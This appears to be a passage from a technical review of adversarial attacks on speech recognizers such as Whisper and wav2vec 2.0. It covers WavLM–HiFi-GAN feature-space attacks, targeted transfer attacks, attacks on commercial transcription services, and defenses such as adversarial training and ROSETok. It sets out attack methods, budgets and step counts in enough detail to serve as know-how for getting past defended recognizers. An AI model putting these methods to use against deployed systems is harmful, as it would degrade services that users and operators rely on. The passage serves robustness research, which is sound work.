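All these tests limit how far the attacker may move the samples of the waveform. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao and colleagues limit the change to a learned description of the speech instead. Their attack has four steps:

1. WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of unlabeled speech, turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors.
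2. The attacker adds a perturbation to these vectors.
3. HiFi-GAN, a neural vocoder, turns the altered vectors back into sound.
4. Whisper small transcribes the sound, and the attacker follows the gradient back through the vocoder to improve the perturbation.

With E for the WavLM encoder and V for the vocoder, the altered recording is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le 0.1\,\lVert E(x)\rVert_2$$

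The attacker can change the features by up to a tenth of their overall size. The loss rewards errors in the transcript, and two penalties keep the speech sounding natural. One penalizes features that change sharply from frame to frame, and the other penalizes too much energy above 6,000 Hz.

The budget doesn't limit how much the new waveform differs from the old one. A vocoder can produce speech that sounds the same while its samples differ completely. Even an inaudible delay of half a millisecond inverts a 1,000 Hz tone, which gives an SNR of −6 dB, lower than any sensible waveform budget would allow.

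Liao and colleagues computed every attack on undefended Whisper small, then ran the same audio through defended versions of it. For the waveform attacks, they chose the settings that did the most damage to the undefended model while keeping three automatic quality scores above 2.5. Each iterative attack ran for 50 steps. MI-FGSM adds momentum to PGD, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby points, which tends to help a perturbation transfer. The muting sound is Raina and colleagues' short clip that makes Whisper output nothing. The table gives WER on audiobook speech, and the adversarial training column is for the standard version.

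| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Random precision with voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2% | 39.2% | 32.3% | 27.3% | 76.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
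| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training protects almost completely against PGD and the muting sound, but VMI-FGSM still causes errors in about three words out of ten, and the feature attack does nearly as much damage as it did without a defense. The other three versions of adversarial training did only slightly better against the feature attack, with a WER of 67% to 71%.

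The vocoder alone did not cause these errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the loss that rewards transcription errors, WER on undefended Whisper small was only 6.6%. They don't report the same check for the defended models, but clean resynthesized speech probably accounts for little of the 71%.

AudioPure's failure is easier to explain than adversarial training's. A vocoder trained on speech mostly produces audio that resembles genuine speech, so the purifier may have nothing to remove. WaveGuard did somewhat better against the feature attack, cutting WER from 75% to 57%, but this was a smaller reduction than against VMI-FGSM, where WER fell from 79% to 55%.

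The feature attack was less effective on other recognizers, but it still caused many errors. WER was 53% on an undefended Whisper large, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 model and 40% on HuBERT, another pretrained recognizer. On HuBERT, WER stayed above 30% under every defense.

Ten volunteers who listened to the feature attack found 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals in direct comparison, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of those they heard alone. Their transcripts of the altered speech had a WER of 5.5%. Liao and colleagues don't report a WER for the volunteers' transcripts of the originals, but 5.5% is low enough that the attack can't have confused them much. The settings chosen for MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM had quality scores barely above the cutoff on two of the three scales. The feature attack therefore sounded better than these attacks while doing more damage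 to the defended models.

The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker, producing the 78% WER mentioned earlier. But that test used only 100 utterances from three speakers in one indoor setting, and it did not include a waveform attack played through the same equipment for comparison.

The Mandarin results are harder to trust. The feature attack produced character error rates of 65% to 75% under all eight defenses, much as in English. But seven of the nine Mandarin error rates for VMI-FGSM, including all four under adversarial training, are 3.2% higher than the matching English rates, to within rounding. Separate measurements in two languages are very unlikely to produce that pattern, so at least one of the two rows probably contains a mistake, and the 30.3% in the table may be affected. AudioPure's Mandarin figures also look wrong, because its character error rate is 27.7% on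 clean speech but only 6.0% on speech preceded by the muting sound.

### What the low and high figures measure

These attacks were not computed on the defended models. PGD's 8.7% therefore shows that perturbations made for the original Whisper small no longer work well after adversarial training, but not how well PGD would work if it used the defended model's own gradients.

Nafez and colleagues' results suggest how large the difference might be. They attacked recognizers trained with TransferBreaker, keeping the attacks equally loud and changing only what was available to the attacker. The table gives the WER under each attack.

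| What the attacker has | Whisper medium, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| Also the training recipe | 44.1% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| Also the private training data | 48.6% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| The defended model's weights | 57.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | 61.0% |

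An attacker with the recipe and the data can train a copy that differs from the real model only in its random starting point. Attacks using this copy were still eight or nine points less effective than attacks using the real model's weights. Most of the increase came earlier, when the attacker learned the recipe and applied it to other speech. The first row most closely matches Liao and colleagues' tests, and by itself it would make the defense look about twice as good as it is against an attacker with the weights.

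The muting sound's drop to 6.1% is even weaker evidence. Sounds made for one Whisper model had already failed on models of other sizes, so further training of any kind might have stopped this one. A proper test would use a new sound computed on the defended model.

Even as a measure of transfer, the 8.7% may not hold elsewhere. Nafez and colleagues' standard adversarial training left WER at 44% under a transferred attack at 27 dB. Liao and colleagues let PGD change each sample by up to 0.02, which could mean an SNR as low as 8 dB for speech at an RMS level of 0.05. The reason for the gap is unclear because the two teams used different languages, model sizes and versions of PGD, and Liao and colleagues don't say how large their training perturbations were.

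Running a transferred attack for longer doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Against TransferBreaker on Polish, PGD with 1,000 steps on the public model gave a WER of 22.5%, slightly less than the 24.2% from 50 steps with momentum. The extra steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the public model, which doesn't help against a different model. The strongest of eight attacks reached 26.0% by making a small random change to the audio at each step, such as a shift in time or pitch. The range from 22.5% to 26.0% is narrow, but all eight attacks were limited to small changes in the waveform, so the results aren't evidence that the defense holds against resynthesized speech.

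The 71.3% figure for the feature attack is a lower limit on the damage, because an attacker with the defended model's gradients could search the same feature budget more effectively. None of the defenses included training on that budget, so the high figures show a gap in what the defenses cover. Liao and colleagues did not test whether training on feature perturbations would close that gap.

Training on small waveform changes can help with some distortions outside the perturbation budget. Nafez and colleagues passed Polish speech through a low-quality telephone codec, which changes the waveform in ways largely unrelated to PGD. WER rose from 9.6% to 17.8% for the ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper medium, but only from 12.0% to 15.6% for the one trained with TransferBreaker. The defended versions of two other recognizers also did better than the ordinary ones on the compressed speech. However,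 the codec's distortions aren't chosen to cause errors, so a model that handles them better could still fail when an attacker searches for the worst distortion.

### Targeted attacks without the weights

The attacks by Liao and colleagues and Nafez and colleagues only introduce errors into the transcript. Targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a transcript the attacker has chosen, seemed for years not to transfer between models. Earlier researchers found almost no transfer even between two copies of DeepSpeech 2 that they had trained in the same way.

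This changed with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Olivier and Raj had already found that part of a chosen sentence could carry over between wav2vec 2.0 models. They also wrote an attack that needs only the pretrained encoder, not a transcript, and pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its output on the original recording. At 30 dB, this attack raised the WER of two recognizers built on that encoder to 29% and 49%. It hardly affected the other designs, or a larger wav2vec 2.0 model with its own pretraining.

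Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then designed a targeted attack to transfer between models. They gave each of 85 audiobook recordings a target sentence of similar length. The attack lowered the combined loss of two pretrained recognizers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps. That many steps could easily overfit the perturbation to those two models, so they used a third recognizer to choose which version to keep. They also left dropout on, which switches off random parts of the network at each step and stops the perturbation from relying on any one part.

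They then tested the results on twelve other recognizers at an average SNR of 30 dB. Their success rate is one minus target WER, so it measures how much of the target sentence the recognizers transcribed, not how often they transcribed all of it.

| Recognizer | Speech used for pretraining | Targeted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT XLarge | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 81% |
| Data2Vec Large | 960 hours of audiobooks | 66% |
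| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 960 hours of audiobooks | 51–56% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 960 hours of audiobooks | 50% |
| WavLM Base | audiobooks and other speech | 22% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 20% |
| Four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining | none | 6–8% |

The attack completely removed the original sentence from the transcripts of all eight self-supervised recognizers, with a ground-truth WER of at least 100%. Models transcribed the attacker's sentence most accurately when they had been pretrained on the same kind of speech as the two models used to create the attack. HuBERT XLarge had the highest score, 81%, but it is a larger version of one of those two models, so this is close to a best case for the attacker.

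The recognizers in this table differ in many ways besides pretraining. To isolate its effect, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 models with and without it and attacked each with perturbations made on the others. Between separately pretrained models fine-tuned on the full 960 hours, character-level success was 25% to 47%. Perturbations made on models without pretraining scored at most 4% on pretrained models and about 20% on other models without pretraining. Those attacks essentially failed, since two unrelated sentences score 15% to 20% by this measure.

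The lower accuracy of the models without pretraining doesn't seem to explain the difference, because pretrained models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcripts were still vulnerable despite similar or higher error rates. However, they were poor models for computing attacks, so pretraining isn't sufficient by itself. The 2022 paper calls self-supervised learning the main cause of transfer, but the evidence better supports "a major cause", the wording in the workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023).

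Olivier and colleagues suggest that self-supervised models learn similar features, so a perturbation that makes one model output an attacker's chosen sentence tends to work on others. If so, a company that builds on a public encoder gives attackers much of what they need, even if it keeps its own weights private. Recognizers without self-supervised pretraining resisted the targeted attack, but their WER still rose to between 63% and 91%.

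Commercial services with secret weights are vulnerable too, at least to untargeted attacks. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) altered audio over 500 steps to push its features in several public encoders away from their normal values, changing each sample by at most 0.03. On English speech, the altered audio raised WER from 2.2% to 46.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, from 3.6% to 49.6% for the Chinese service iFlytek, and from 3.5% to 20.0% for ByteDance's Doubao. Random noise of similar strength left WER below 7% for all three.

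The SNR was only 16 dB, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the perturbation is inaudible. They compare the noise to that of a café or a street, and listeners rated the sound quality 3.0 out of 5.

### Training on feature-level attacks

Zhang and colleagues also built ROSETok, the closest thing so far to a defense trained on an attack of this kind. It is a speech tokenizer, a front end that converts speech into a compact form for a language model. They first trained it on about 97,000 hours of speech with added random noise, teaching it to reconstruct the clean audio and match the features that Whisper's encoder computes from that audio. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack.

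They connected each tokenizer to a small language model and tested how well it understood spoken commands. Higher scores are better.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | Feature-level attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StableToken, built to resist noise | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, noise training only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, also trained on the attack | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Training ROSETok on the attack recovered about half of the performance it had lost under that attack. Performance on clean speech barely fell, but the score with random noise dropped by nearly four points. The recovery is encouraging because it suggests that training can reduce at least some feature-level weaknesses.

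But the test was easy for the defender. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack, and computed it on other encoders, so nobody has attacked ROSETok through its own gradients. Joshi and colleagues' denoiser was also trained on stored attacks, and its WER was 94% once the attacker took the denoiser into account and ran 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues' task, understanding a command from a short list, is also easier than transcribing a sentence.

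ROSETok's training doesn't cover resynthesized speech either. Zhang and colleagues measure the damage in the features, but they add the perturbation to the waveform and limit its size there. On multi-speaker English, the purifier AudioPure cut the recognizer VibeVoice's WER from 104% to 22% under Zhang and colleagues' attack, but it barely weakened Liao and colleagues' attack on Whisper small. The recognizers differ, but the results fit the idea that purifiers remove added noise more easily than changes built into the speech.

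As of early December 2026, no published recognizer seems to have been trained on Liao and colleagues' attack. The computing time needed is an obstacle, but not a prohibitive one. At their speed of ten seconds per recording, attacking LibriSpeech's 281,000 training recordings once would take about a month on one data-center graphics card, or about a week with 10 steps instead of 50. Attacking only the 100-hour portion would take a little over three days at 50 steps. A developer could store and reuse those examples, but would run the same risk as with the denoiser. Recomputing them as the recognizer changes would take more computing time but give a much better idea of whether the gap can be closed.
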